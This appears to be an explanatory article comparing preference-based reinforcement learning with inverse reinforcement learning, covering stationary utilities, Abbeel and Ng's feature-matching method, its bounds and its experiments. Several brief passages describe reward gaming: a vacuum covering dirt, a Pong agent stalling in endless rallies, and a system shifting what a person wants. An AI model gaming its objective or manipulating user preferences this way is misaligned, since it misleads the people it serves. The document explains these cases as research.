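# Inferring a stationary utility function from trajectory preferences, compared with inverse reinforcement learning

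## What is being inferred, and what does "stationary" mean?

Preference-based reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning are two ways to teach a machine what to do when nobody can write the goal as a formula. Both grew out of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A person has to supply the reward function, which assigns a numerical reward to each thing the program might do.

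For many tasks, people can't write down the reward function themselves. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A driver trades following distance against speed, keeps away from the curb and from pedestrians, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and tries not to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could state the weights. A carelessly chosen reward can go badly wrong. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no dirt, and so may cover the dirt up. The survey also discusses tasks such as planning cancer treatment, where a patient's death ought to carry an infinite penalty. Standard algorithms can't handle infinite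 numbers, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite one.

The learner then needs a substitute for the missing reward. One option is a demonstration, where an expert does the task and the learner infers what reward the expert seems to be pursuing. This is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The other is a comparison, where a person watches two attempts and picks the better one. Preference-based reinforcement learning learns from these comparisons, which require less of the person than a demonstration does. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) uses them because of the difficulty of demonstrating tasks in swarm robotics. A human can hardly act as one small robot among many and usually does not know what that robot ought to be doing, but can still tell a better performance from a worse one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano,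 Leike and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about robots with many joints and bodies very unlike a human's.

The person plays a different role in each method, although the literature often uses "expert" for both. Strictly, an expert is someone whose behaviour the learner observes, as in inverse reinforcement learning. In learning from trajectory preferences, the person is an evaluator, who compares trajectories regardless of who produced them and need not be able to perform any of them.

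### The common setting

The shared setting is a Markov decision process without reward, which Abbeel and Ng named MDP\R. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The discount factor gives step t a weight of γᵗ, so later steps count for less. An ordinary Markov decision process also has a reward function, which is the unknown here.

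A trajectory τ is a sequence of states and the actions taken in them, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on to a last state sₙ. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. One policy may produce many different trajectories, since both the policy and the transitions can involve chance. The preference learner must therefore learn a policy from an evaluator's judgments of trajectories. Wirth and Fürnkranz (2013), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat getting from trajectories to a policy as the key step of the problem.

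Most methods describe each state and action by a short list of features φ(s, a), such as whether the car has just hit something or which lane it is in. They assume that the function to be inferred is a weighted sum of those features, u(s, a) = w · φ(s, a), so learning means finding the weights w. Abbeel and Ng defined their features over states alone and noted that using state-action features adds no difficulty. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the weighted sum can represent any function of states and actions, so linearity is not a restriction in principle. In practice, choosing a few features builds in a good deal of prior knowledge about the task.

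Wirth and Fürnkranz define comparisons between trajectories using the relation "at least as good as". An evaluator strictly prefers τ₁ to τ₂, written τ₁ ≻ τ₂, if τ₁ is at least as good as τ₂ and the reverse does not hold. The evaluator is indifferent if each is at least as good as the other. If neither is at least as good as the other, the two are incomparable. Incomparability differs from indifference because the evaluator has not ranked the two trajectories at all, even as equals.

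### Four routes through a garden

For example, a robot has to cross a garden to reach a gate. It can take four routes from the same starting point, each five steps long, which differ in how many steps land on flowers and how many in mud. Each step on flowers lowers utility by *a*, each step in mud lowers it by *b*, and any other step leaves it unchanged. The gardener's true values are *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, which the learner does not know.

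| Route | Steps on flowers | Steps in mud | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| C | 3 | 0 | −9 |
| D | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The gardener therefore ranks the routes A, B, D, C, from best to worst. If the gardener takes route A to the gate, the learner has a demonstration. If the gardener watches the robot take B and then D and says that B was better, the learner has a comparison between two routes the gardener would never have chosen.

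The garden example also shows where incomparability comes from. Suppose the gardener cares about flowers and mud but has no rate of exchange between them. Then A beats D because it has less mud and harms no more flowers, and B beats C because it harms fewer flowers and has no more mud. The other four pairs can't be ranked. For example, A spares the flowers and B avoids the mud, but nothing settles which matters more. Such preferences form only a partial order, and the best a learner can do is list the routes that no other route beats, here A and B. Once the gardener has values for *a* and *b*, every pair can be compared because each route has a numerical value.

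A learner that fits a single number to each trajectory thus assumes, before it sees any data, that every pair can be compared. Christiano and colleagues let evaluators say that they could not compare two clips, then excluded those pairs from the data. This is a reasonable way to fit a model, but it discards the answers that the model cannot represent.

### The assumption and its parts

Value-based preference learning explains comparisons by one numerical function. Write u(s, a) for the step utility, the number that belongs to taking action a in state s, and U(τ) for the trajectory utility, the number that belongs to a whole trajectory. The central assumption is

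$$U(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}u(s_t,a_t),\qquad \tau_1\succ\tau_2\iff U(\tau_1)>U(\tau_2).$$

This describes an evaluator who never makes mistakes. Real evaluators do, so the fitting methods assume only that the evaluator is more likely to choose the better trajectory. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a sum of the same form, usually discounted, but relates it to the data by assuming that the expert is trying to maximize the expected sum. Wirth and Fürnkranz point out that one can read a demonstration as an implicit preference for the demonstrated behaviour over all other behaviour.

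The formula looks innocent. It packs together three claims, and evidence against one of them need not touch the others.

Additivity is the claim that the evaluator adds up the steps with equal weight. Three trampled flowers are then exactly three times as bad as one, and a stretch of mud can offset a flower. By contrast, a gardener who judges each route by its worst moment would rank A and D equal, because the worst moment in both is mud, and B and C equal but lower, because the worst moment in both is a trampled flower. No values of *a* and *b* give that ranking, because the tie between A and D requires *b* = 0 and the tie between B and C requires *a* = 0, which makes all four routes equal.

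The sum also uses the same u at every step, whatever came before. Flattening a flower subtracts 3 whether it happens at the first step or the fifth, and whether or not the robot has already flattened its neighbours. A gardener who thinks that the first footprint ruins the bed and further ones hardly matter would subtract only 3 for C, which ties it with B and puts it ahead of D. Again, no fixed *a* and *b* can reproduce this ranking. The tie forces *a* = 0, which puts B and C at zero. A and D then have to lie on the same side of zero, but this gardener ranks A above B and D below it.

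A standard repair is to enlarge the state. If the state records whether the bed is already ruined, "first footprint" becomes a feature of the present state, and the sum of step utilities works again. The drawback, as Akrour and colleagues remark about the Markov property in general, is a bigger state space. Christiano and colleagues made a modest version of this repair for Atari video games, where their reward depended on the last four observations. For cases in which the whole past matters, they suggested a recurrent network, which carries a memory forward. Wirth and colleagues warn that splitting the trajectory utility into step utilities becomes error-prone when the evaluator knows something that the state leaves out.

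Additivity restricts the possible preferences over trajectories only if a step's utility u cannot depend on earlier steps. If it can, any evaluation of a five-step route can be written as a sum by assigning zero to the first four steps and the whole value to the fifth. *Preference Transformer* (2023) lists as separate assumptions of earlier work that the reward depends only on the current state and action and that the evaluator sums rewards with equal weights. Its own model drops both, with rewards that depend on history and a learned weight for each step.

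Discounting is a milder departure. With γ = 0.9, two steps in mud at the start of a route lower the utility by 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and the same two steps at the end lower it by about 1.39, so the counts in the table would no longer be enough to determine the utility. But the step utility itself doesn't change. Only its weight does, by a rule known in advance, so Abbeel and Ng's discounted reward is stationary too. The 2013 survey includes the discount in its sum. In the 2017 survey, Wirth and colleagues report that preference methods set γ to 1 in the trajectory utility because evaluators should not have to think about decay. They see no great harm in this, since the trajectories are finite. Christiano and colleagues, whose clips last one or two seconds, interpret the lack of a discount as indifference about when things happen within the clip, and add that a discount would also have been reasonable.

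The last part of the assumption is that u does not change while the learner gathers its data. Suppose the gardener prefers B to D on Monday, then replants the bed with something rarer, so that *a* rises from 3 to 5. On Friday B is worth −5 and D is still worth −4, so the gardener prefers D. Both answers are sincere, but no single *a* and *b* can fit them both, and a learner that pools them will probably attribute the contradiction to carelessness. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops this part of the assumption. In its model the reward function has a parameter that can change from step to step along with the state, and the machine's own actions can affect the change. A system might then do well by altering what the person wants, which a model with a fixed u cannot describe.

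### A stationary utility is not a stationary policy

The field used the word "stationary" before anyone applied it to preferences. Abbeel and Ng search among stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend on the current state and not on the time. In "stationary utility", the word describes how behaviour is valued rather than the behaviour itself.

A stationary utility function and a stationary policy often go together. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the standard case, in which the problem has no final date, the rewards and transition probabilities never change, and the best policy is a fixed function of the state. With a deadline, the best policy can change over time even if the utility function doesn't. Suppose the gate shuts after five steps, and the robot comes to a fork where a dry path needs three more steps and a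 muddy one needs only one. The robot should take the dry path if it has three steps left but the muddy path if it has one, even though the penalty for mud is the same. A stationary policy also doesn't show that a fixed utility function produced it, since a toy that turns left at every wall follows a stationary policy too.

### Why "utility" and not "reward"

Mathematically, "reward" and "utility" name the same kind of function here. Rawat and Rust, whose survey connects the machine-learning work to a parallel tradition in economics, call r(s, a) "the reward or utility function". *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) shows that a reward learned by IRL also defines a utility for trajectories, which is calculated by summing the discounted features along the trajectory and applying the learned weights. Preference researchers still prefer "utility", and the surveys explain why.

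Wirth and Fürnkranz, crediting Akrour and colleagues, say that a reward function in the usual setting does not change, while the utility of a trajectory can change as new preferences come in. For example, Akrour and colleagues' 2011 method groups a robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and learns a weight for each cluster. A weight may go up or down during training, so a condition that looks valuable early on can lose its value later. *APRIL* indexes the utility by the round of learning. Wirth and colleagues repeat the distinction in 2017 and add that the evaluator's preferences may come from a true reward that depends on more than the present state and that nobody could reconstruct. The learner only needs to find a function that leads to the same best policy, and they use "utility" to mark this more modest aim. They also note that their usage may differ from that of utility theory.

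A utility function can be *stationary* while the learner's estimate of it changes, and the surveys chose the word "utility" partly because the estimate changes. Suppose the learner has heard only that A beats B, and guesses *a* = 5 and *b* = 1, which fits. It then hears that B beats D, but its guess gives B −5 and D −4, so it has to lower *a* to less than four times *b*. The estimate has changed, but the gardener's utility hasn't. Christiano and colleagues keep the word "reward" and call their learned version of it possibly non-stationary in this sense; they chose training algorithms that tolerate a shifting target. A changing estimate is compatible with a fixed *u*, but a gardener who replants the bed is not.

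### Where the two methods came from

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is older than learning from trajectory preferences. Wirth and Fürnkranz cite Stuart Russell's abstract *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998) for the idea. Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and found that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method aims to perform about as well as the expert, whether or not it recovers the expert's reward. Two early preference-based methods appeared in 2011, one from Akrour and colleagues and the other in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues expanded the second in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2012), and *APRIL* appeared the same year. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis recast IRL as preference elicitation in *Preference elicitation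 and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011). The 2013 survey sorted the preference methods into two families. Relational methods compare policies directly, for instance by which is more likely to produce the preferred trajectory, and can rank policies in a cycle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. Value-based methods avoid such cycles by giving each policy a number.

The value-based family became the most common, and its methods usually scored a segment by the plain sum of its rewards. Knox and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the segment's "partial return". They found that nearly all recent work relied on it, including work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, as the approach became known when applied to language models. They proposed a different account of how people choose. *SP3O* (2026) says that most existing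 work still assumes the undiscounted sum.

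## How does Abbeel and Ng's method learn from an expert's behaviour?

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell assumed that the learner knows the transition probabilities and observes optimal behaviour. They wanted to infer rewards to teach machines skills and to find out what reward a natural system is maximizing. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give foraging bees and singing birds as examples of natural systems.

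### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

If a policy is optimal, no other action would ever have been better. To turn this into a condition on the reward, let R be the list of rewards, one for each state. Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities when the expert's policy chooses the actions, and P_a the matrix when the action is always a. A state is worth its own reward plus the discounted worth of whatever comes next, so the list of state values is V = R + γP_πV, which rearranges to V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, from every state, no action leads on average to more valuable states than the expert's own action does:

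$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every action }a.$$

Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition from Bellman's optimality equation, the standard test of whether a policy can be improved. Many rewards satisfy it. Doubling every reward leaves the inequalities true, and a reward of zero everywhere satisfies them whatever the expert does, because every policy is then equally good. Slides from Brown University (2024) call the problem under-constrained for this reason. In the garden, A is the best route whenever mud carries a penalty and the penalty for a flower is more than twice that for mud. The gardener's choice of A therefore fits penalties of 3 for a flower and 1 for mud, but also 300 and 1.

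Ng and Russell suggested using a linear program to find the reward that separates the observed policy as far as possible from worse policies. Two of their three algorithms need the expert's whole policy, and the third needs only a finite set of trajectories. This heuristic rules out the zero reward and gives a definite answer, but the behaviour gives no evidence that the expert's own reward is the one with the widest separation. Later methods, such as maximum-entropy and Bayesian IRL, replace the heuristic with a probability model of the expert.

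### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng avoided much of the difficulty by trying only to match the expert's performance, although their learner still infers rewards in the process.

A simpler way to reach that goal would be to copy the expert's action in each state, and most earlier work on learning from demonstrations did this with supervised learning. Another approach had a robot arm follow a demonstrated path and penalized it for straying. Abbeel and Ng point out that following the expert's path would fail on a highway because the traffic is different each time. They preferred to learn a reward because reinforcement learning is based on the assumption that the reward is the most succinct and transferable description of a task.

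They take the true reward to be w* · φ(s, a), with k known features that each lie between 0 and 1. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so the reward at any step lies between −1 and 1. Each policy π then has a vector of k feature expectations,

$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ \pi\Big].$$

Each entry of the feature expectations μ(π) is the discounted total of one feature, averaged over the randomness in the policy and the transitions. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, call the name "feature expectations" somewhat misleading because it leaves out that these are accumulated totals. Because the reward is linear in the features, the expected discounted reward of a policy is w* · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value under every weight vector, even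 if they choose different actions.

The learner estimates the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging the discounted feature totals over m demonstrations. In practice, it cuts off each demonstration after a finite number of steps. Abbeel and Ng show that stopping after log_γ(ε(1 − γ)) steps adds an error of at most ε. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this is about 690 steps.

Now suppose the learner finds a policy π̃ whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's. Write ‖w‖₁ for the sum of the absolute weights and ‖w‖₂ for the ordinary Euclidean length. For every w with ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1,

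$$|w\cdot\mu(\tilde\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E|\ \le\ \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E\|_2\ \le\ 1\cdot\epsilon=\epsilon.$$

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because a vector's Euclidean length is never more than the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The bound holds for every admissible weight vector, including the expert's unknown one. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) concludes that a learner can match feature expectations instead of trying to recover the true weights.

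The derivation does not assume that the expert is optimal. Abbeel and Ng describe the expert as trying to maximize the reward "without necessarily succeeding". This assumption is weaker than Ng and Russell's requirement of optimal behaviour, but it also means that the learner matches the expert's performance even if that performance is poor.

### The max-margin algorithm

The method needs a planner, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that finds the best policy for a given reward function. It works as follows.

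1. Pick any policy π⁽⁰⁾ and compute its feature expectations μ⁽⁰⁾.
2. Find the weight vector w, with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. This margin is t = max_w min_j w · (μ_E − μ⁽ʲ⁾).
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, give the planner the reward w · φ and let it find the best policy.
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add them to the list, and return to step 2.

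In step 2, the inverse reinforcement learning step, the learner guesses a reward that would explain why the expert did not behave like any of the policies on the list. The limit on the length of w makes this a quadratic program, whereas Ng and Russell's version was linear. A support vector machine does the same calculation to separate two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here one group contains only the expert's point and the other contains the points of the policies found so far.

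Step 4 tests the guessed reward. If that reward has a loophole, the planner finds a policy that exploits it. The method then adds that policy to the list, and the next guess must account for it.

When the algorithm stops, at least one policy on the list comes within ε of the expert's performance, whatever the true weights are. But which policy does so may depend on those weights, which the learner doesn't know. Abbeel and Ng therefore suggest that a person examine the policies and pick one that performs acceptably. The person needs to examine at most k + 1 policies because, by Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in k dimensions is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of them.

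The alternative, which needs no human help, is to solve a second quadratic program to find the mixture of policies whose feature expectations come closest to the expert's. The machine follows a mixture by drawing one of its policies at random at the start and using it throughout, so the mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of its members'. The closest mixture's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, so the bound above applies to it directly. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, showed how to turn any such mixture into a single stationary policy of equal value. They compute how often the mixture would take each action in each state, giving less weight to later occurrences, and have the new policy choose actions in each state in those proportions.

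### The projection version, worked on the four routes

Abbeel and Ng also give a version that needs no quadratic program while it runs. It keeps one running point μ̄, which is always an average of the policies found so far, and its weights are simply the arrow from that point to the expert's, w = μ_E − μ̄. Once the planner has found the best policy for those weights, with feature expectations μ, the algorithm draws a line from μ̄ to μ and moves to the place on the line nearest the expert:

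$$\bar\mu_{\text{new}}=\bar\mu+\frac{(\mu-\bar\mu)\cdot(\mu_E-\bar\mu)}{(\mu-\bar\mu)\cdot(\mu-\bar\mu)}\,(\mu-\bar\mu).$$

It stops when the distance from μ̄ to μ_E is at most ε.

In the garden, the two features are steps on flowers and steps in mud. Without discounting, the gardener's demonstration of route A gives μ_E = (0, 2). Suppose the learner starts with route B, so μ̄ = (1, 0). The first weights are then (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2). They penalise steps on flowers and reward steps in mud, because the gardener stepped on fewer flowers and in more mud than route B does.

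The planner then picks D, the muddiest route, because it has the highest score under these weights. D's point is (0, 4), so the line from B to D runs in the direction (−1, 4). The fraction in the formula is 9/17, and the running point moves to (8/17, 36/17). The new weights are (−8/17, −2/17), which are proportional to (−4, −1). Mud now lowers a route's score, and a flower lowers it four times as much.

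| Route | Flowers, mud | Score under (−1, 2) | Score under (−4, −1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| B | 1, 0 | −1 | −4 | −3 |
| C | 3, 0 | −3 | −12 | −9 |
| D | 0, 4 | 8 | −4 | −4 |

The planner now picks A, which matches the demonstration exactly, so the algorithm stops after one more update. It has recovered the behaviour but not the utility function. The inferred cost ratio is 4 instead of 3, and B and D tie although the gardener prefers B. They tie because the new weights are perpendicular to the line through B and D, so both routes get the same score. The max-margin version gives the same weights here.

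The result also depends on the tolerance, ε. After the first update the running point is about 0.49 from the expert's, so with ε = 0.5 the algorithm would have stopped before it found A. The closest mixture would have taken B with probability 8/17 and D with probability 9/17. Under the gardener's true weights, scaled to (−0.75, −0.25) so that their absolute values add up to 1, this mixture is worth about 0.38 less than A. That difference is within the guarantee, even though the robot would never take the route it was shown.

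### Matching a poor expert

Syed and Schapire point out that, under this guarantee, a learner that matches the expert's feature expectations does almost as well as the expert but also "almost as badly". Suppose the gardener absent-mindedly takes B, and the learner starts from D. The planner first picks C, and the next weights are proportional to (−4, −3). B is the best route under these weights, so the learner copies the gardener's mistake and infers weights that justify it.

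Their own algorithm avoids the upper limit by using more prior knowledge. The designer must state in advance whether each feature is good or bad, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed advantage over the expert under any weights with those signs. Sometimes that policy is much better than the expert's. A person who inspects the policies returned by Abbeel and Ng's method might also find one that beats the expert, but this isn't guaranteed.

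In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Paul Christiano reads the method as a form of imitation. In his account, the weights define a test that distinguishes the expert from the machine, and the planner searches for behaviour that passes it. The machine will then reproduce every quirk of the expert that the features can measure. He says the method can also fail when the planner is weaker than the expert. Suppose a human player sometimes collects a star in a video game and the machine can't learn to do so. The learner may settle on a reward for stars because collecting them distinguishes the human from the machine. The machine may then pursue stars and score badly, even if it could have matched the human's score without them.

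This failure can happen only if the planner doesn't find the best policy. Abbeel and Ng assume that it does, to keep the exposition simple, and say that approximate planners add no special difficulty. In *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, Ambainis and Lim (2025) bound the number of iterations by an expression with ε² minus the planner's error in the denominator, so the error must be smaller than ε². With a tolerance ε of 0.1, the planner would have to come within 0.01 of the best possible value.

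### How many iterations?

Abbeel and Ng's first theorem guarantees that both versions stop after at most

$$n=O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)$$

iterations, where O(·) hides a constant factor. The proof is geometric. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, so its discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). The feature expectations of two policies can therefore be at most √k/(1 − γ) apart, and this is the greatest distance the algorithm might have to close.

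Under the current weights, the planner's new policy does at least as well as the expert. Its point therefore lies at least as far along the arrow as the expert's, and moving towards it brings the running point closer to μ_E. As long as the remaining distance is at least ε, each iteration multiplies it by no more than

$$\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{k+(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}}.$$

This factor is just below 1 when there are many features, the discount factor is close to 1, or the tolerance is small. That produces the term k/((1 − γ)²ε²) in the theorem. The logarithm comes from the ratio of the starting distance to the tolerance.

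Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues tightened the bound in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019). They showed that the projection version is essentially an optimization method that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956. The feature expectations that policies and their mixtures can reach form a polytope, a many-sided solid whose corners come from deterministic policies. There are far too many of these policies to list, but a planner can find the best corner in any direction without listing them. Known results about Frank and Wolfe's method remove the logarithm from the theorem. Zahavy and colleagues also tried a variant that can reduce the weight of policies that earlier iterations added to the mixture unnecessarily. The number of iterations it needs grows only with log(1/ε), although the constant depends on the shape of the polytope. The variant converged faster than the original on a small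 gridworld and in a driving simulator.

### How many demonstrations?

The second theorem covers the realistic case, where the learner estimates μ_E from m demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's value is no more than ε below the expert's if

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

The proof allows half of ε for errors in estimating μ_E and half for the distance that remains when the algorithm stops. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of m bounded samples is far from the true mean, and halving the permitted error takes four times as many samples. The logarithm in the sample bound comes from requiring all k estimates to be accurate at the same time. The factor k in front comes from measuring error as a Euclidean distance, because the proof must keep each feature's error within ε/(2√k) to keep the whole vector's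 error within ε/2.

That factor may be avoidable. Syed and Schapire's corresponding bound grows only with the logarithm of k, and after an exchange with Abbeel they believed that the same analysis covers the projection method. This is because the absolute weights add up to at most 1, so if every feature is accurate to within ε, the value is too, and the Euclidean distance doesn't matter.

The original bounds are very cautious. For 15 features, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible value, and 95% confidence, the second theorem requires about 19,000 demonstrations. If μ_E is known exactly, the shrinking factor in the first proof gives a limit of about 11,000 iterations. Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, which also had 15 features, used one demonstration and 30 iterations for each driving style.

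### When the reward is not linear in the features

The bounds assume that the features can express the expert's reward exactly. If they can't, the true reward is w* · φ plus an error at each state. Abbeel and Ng state that the learned policy can then do worse than the expert by at most an extra O(‖error‖∞), where ‖error‖∞ is the largest error at any state.

The constant hidden in that expression can be large. An error at every step can add up to 1/(1 − γ) times its size, and the effect doubles if the errors raise the expert's return and lower the learner's. With γ = 0.99, the combined factor is 200, so a small error at each step can become large over a long trajectory.

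Giving every state and action its own feature would remove the misfit, but it has two drawbacks. The number of demonstrations in the second theorem grows slightly faster than k, and a separate feature for every state gives no information about states the expert never visited. Abbeel and Ng left non-linear rewards and the automatic construction of features as open problems. Levine, Popović and Koltun addressed feature construction in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010) and non-linear rewards in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011).

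### The gridworld experiment

Abbeel and Ng first tested the method on grids of 128 by 128 cells. The machine could try to move in four directions, but each move had a 30% chance of failing and sending it in a random direction. They divided each grid into 64 regions of 16 by 16 cells, with one feature for each region. Each region had a 10% chance of carrying a positive reward, and the expert followed the optimal policy for those rewards.

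When the expert's feature expectations were known exactly, the two versions converged at similar speeds over 30 iterations, and the projection version did slightly better. Abbeel and Ng then varied the number of demonstrations and compared their method with three simpler ones. The first copied the expert's action in any state where it had seen the expert act, and otherwise acted at random. The other two used a single rule for each region. One chose each action as often as the expert did there, and the other always chose the expert's most common action there.

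The inverse reinforcement learning method came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the other methods needed. The rules for whole regions never came close, because the best action can differ between cells in the same region. When Abbeel and Ng gave the learner the regions that carried a reward in advance, it needed even fewer demonstrations.

The test suited the method well because the features matched the true reward exactly, the expert was optimal, and the planner was exact and knew the transition probabilities. The researchers also used the true reward, which a learner in practice would not have, to score the best policy in the returned set. The experiment is good evidence that a compact reward function can reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but it doesn't test how well a person would choose among the policies.

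### The driving experiment

The second experiment used a simulated highway on which the learner's car drove at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other cars. It could drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Because its speed was fixed, it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a collision. Five of the 15 features recorded the car's position across the road, and the other ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane.

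One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The "nice" style avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, while the "nasty" one hit as many cars as possible. A third style kept to the right lane but left the road to avoid cars, and a fourth drove off the road on the right but came back to hit cars. The last stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars. The researchers ran the algorithm for 30 iterations on each demonstration and then picked a policy by inspection.

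| Style | Collision feature, demonstration | Collision feature, learned policy | Inferred weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Nasty | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
| Right lane, nice | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Right lane, nasty | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 |
| Middle lane | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |

Abbeel and Ng report that the learned driving resembled the demonstration in every case, though some features matched less closely than others. In the nasty style, for example, the demonstrator spent about 47% of the time in the middle lane, and the learned policy about 32%. Nobody had written down a true reward for any style, so the researchers could not measure how well the policies performed by the demonstrator's own standard.

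Abbeel and Ng found that the inferred weights generally made intuitive sense, but stressed that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. The collision weights have the expected signs. But in the nasty right-lane style, where both the demonstrator and the learned policy spent over 70% of the time off the road, the weight on the right lane (0.0590) is slightly higher than the weight on driving off the road to the right (0.0564). The preference for driving off the road presumably comes from the distance features, so someone who read only the lane weights would wrongly conclude that the driver preferred the right lane.

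## How is a utility function fitted to preferences between trajectories?

A preference learner usually needs the evaluator throughout, whereas the expert in Abbeel and Ng's method only gives demonstrations before learning begins. The preference learner produces the trajectories itself, and its behaviour depends on the utility it has fitted so far, so it alternates between fitting and acting.

### The loop

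Wirth and colleagues gave the general procedure in their 2017 survey:

1. The machine follows its current policy and records some trajectories.
2. It selects a pair, and the evaluator says which one is better.
3. A fitting procedure finds the utility that agrees best with all the answers so far.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm, or some other search, improves the policy under that utility.
5. The machine returns to step 1 with the new policy.

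Abbeel and Ng's algorithm also alternates between finding weights and finding a policy. But *APRIL* points out that the expert's demonstration in this algorithm by construction outranks every policy the machine finds. Each round therefore adds a constraint without anyone judging the new policy. In the preference loop, each round adds a person's answer about whether the new trajectory is better than the best one so far.

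Collecting all the answers at the start would be simpler, but the early trajectories may not show enough to fit the utility function well. When Christiano and colleagues tried this on the video game Pong, the fitted reward sometimes penalized losing a point but did not reward scoring one, so the machine kept the ball in play in endless, identical rallies.

Human answers are harder to get than simulated trajectories, so the choice of pairs matters. Suppose the gardener has said that route A beats route B, which means that *a*, the penalty for a flower, is more than twice *b*, the penalty for mud. If the learner already assigns mud a penalty, it can predict that A beats D, because D has more mud and no fewer flowers. Asking about B and D would show whether *a* is above or below 4*b*.

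In *APRIL*, Akrour and colleagues formalize this idea by considering every weight vector that fits the answers so far. A candidate trajectory divides these vectors into those that rank it above the current best trajectory and those that don't. They choose the candidate for which the winner of the comparison has the highest expected utility, since the aim is to find good trajectories rather than to pin down every weight. Christiano and colleagues used a cruder rule. They fitted several reward functions to different samples of the answers and asked about the pairs for which the functions' predictions differed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

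### Trajectories, states or steps

The learner can fit a utility to whole trajectories, to the long-term prospects of states, or to single steps.

In 2011, Akrour and colleagues scored whole trajectories by the share of time a robot spent in each cluster of sensor and motor readings. They improved the policy by trying small changes to the robot's controller and keeping those that scored well, so they did not need to determine which step made a trajectory good. If all trajectories have the same length, though, each share of time is a count of steps divided by a constant, so the score is also a sum of step utilities.

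The long-term value of a state measures how well things will go from there if the machine acts well. In the garden, a muddy square beside the gate can have a higher long-term value than a dry square on the far side of the flower bed. A machine with these values can choose the action whose next state has the highest expected value, but it also needs the transition probabilities. The values depend on the particular garden, so moving the gate would change them.

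A step utility still applies when the gate moves, because stepping on flowers or mud has the same utility as before. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can also use it as an ordinary reward. The stationary utility function is a step utility.

The surveys use "value-based" in two senses. In 2013, Wirth and Fürnkranz applied it to every method that gives policies a numerical utility. In 2017, Wirth and colleagues applied it only to methods that learn the long-term value of states. They called methods that learn trajectory utilities "return-based" and methods that learn step utilities "reward-based". A method that fits step utilities is therefore value-based in the 2013 survey but reward-based in the 2017 one. The name "value-based preference learning" follows the 2013 usage.

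### Methods that do without a utility

Some methods rank policies or actions directly from comparisons. The 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues describes one by Busa-Fekete and colleagues that runs two policies, obtains a preference between the resulting trajectories, and ranks each policy by how often its trajectories win. This requires no features and no assumption that utilities add up along a trajectory. But comparing two policies doesn't show how a third would rank, so every new policy needs new comparisons.

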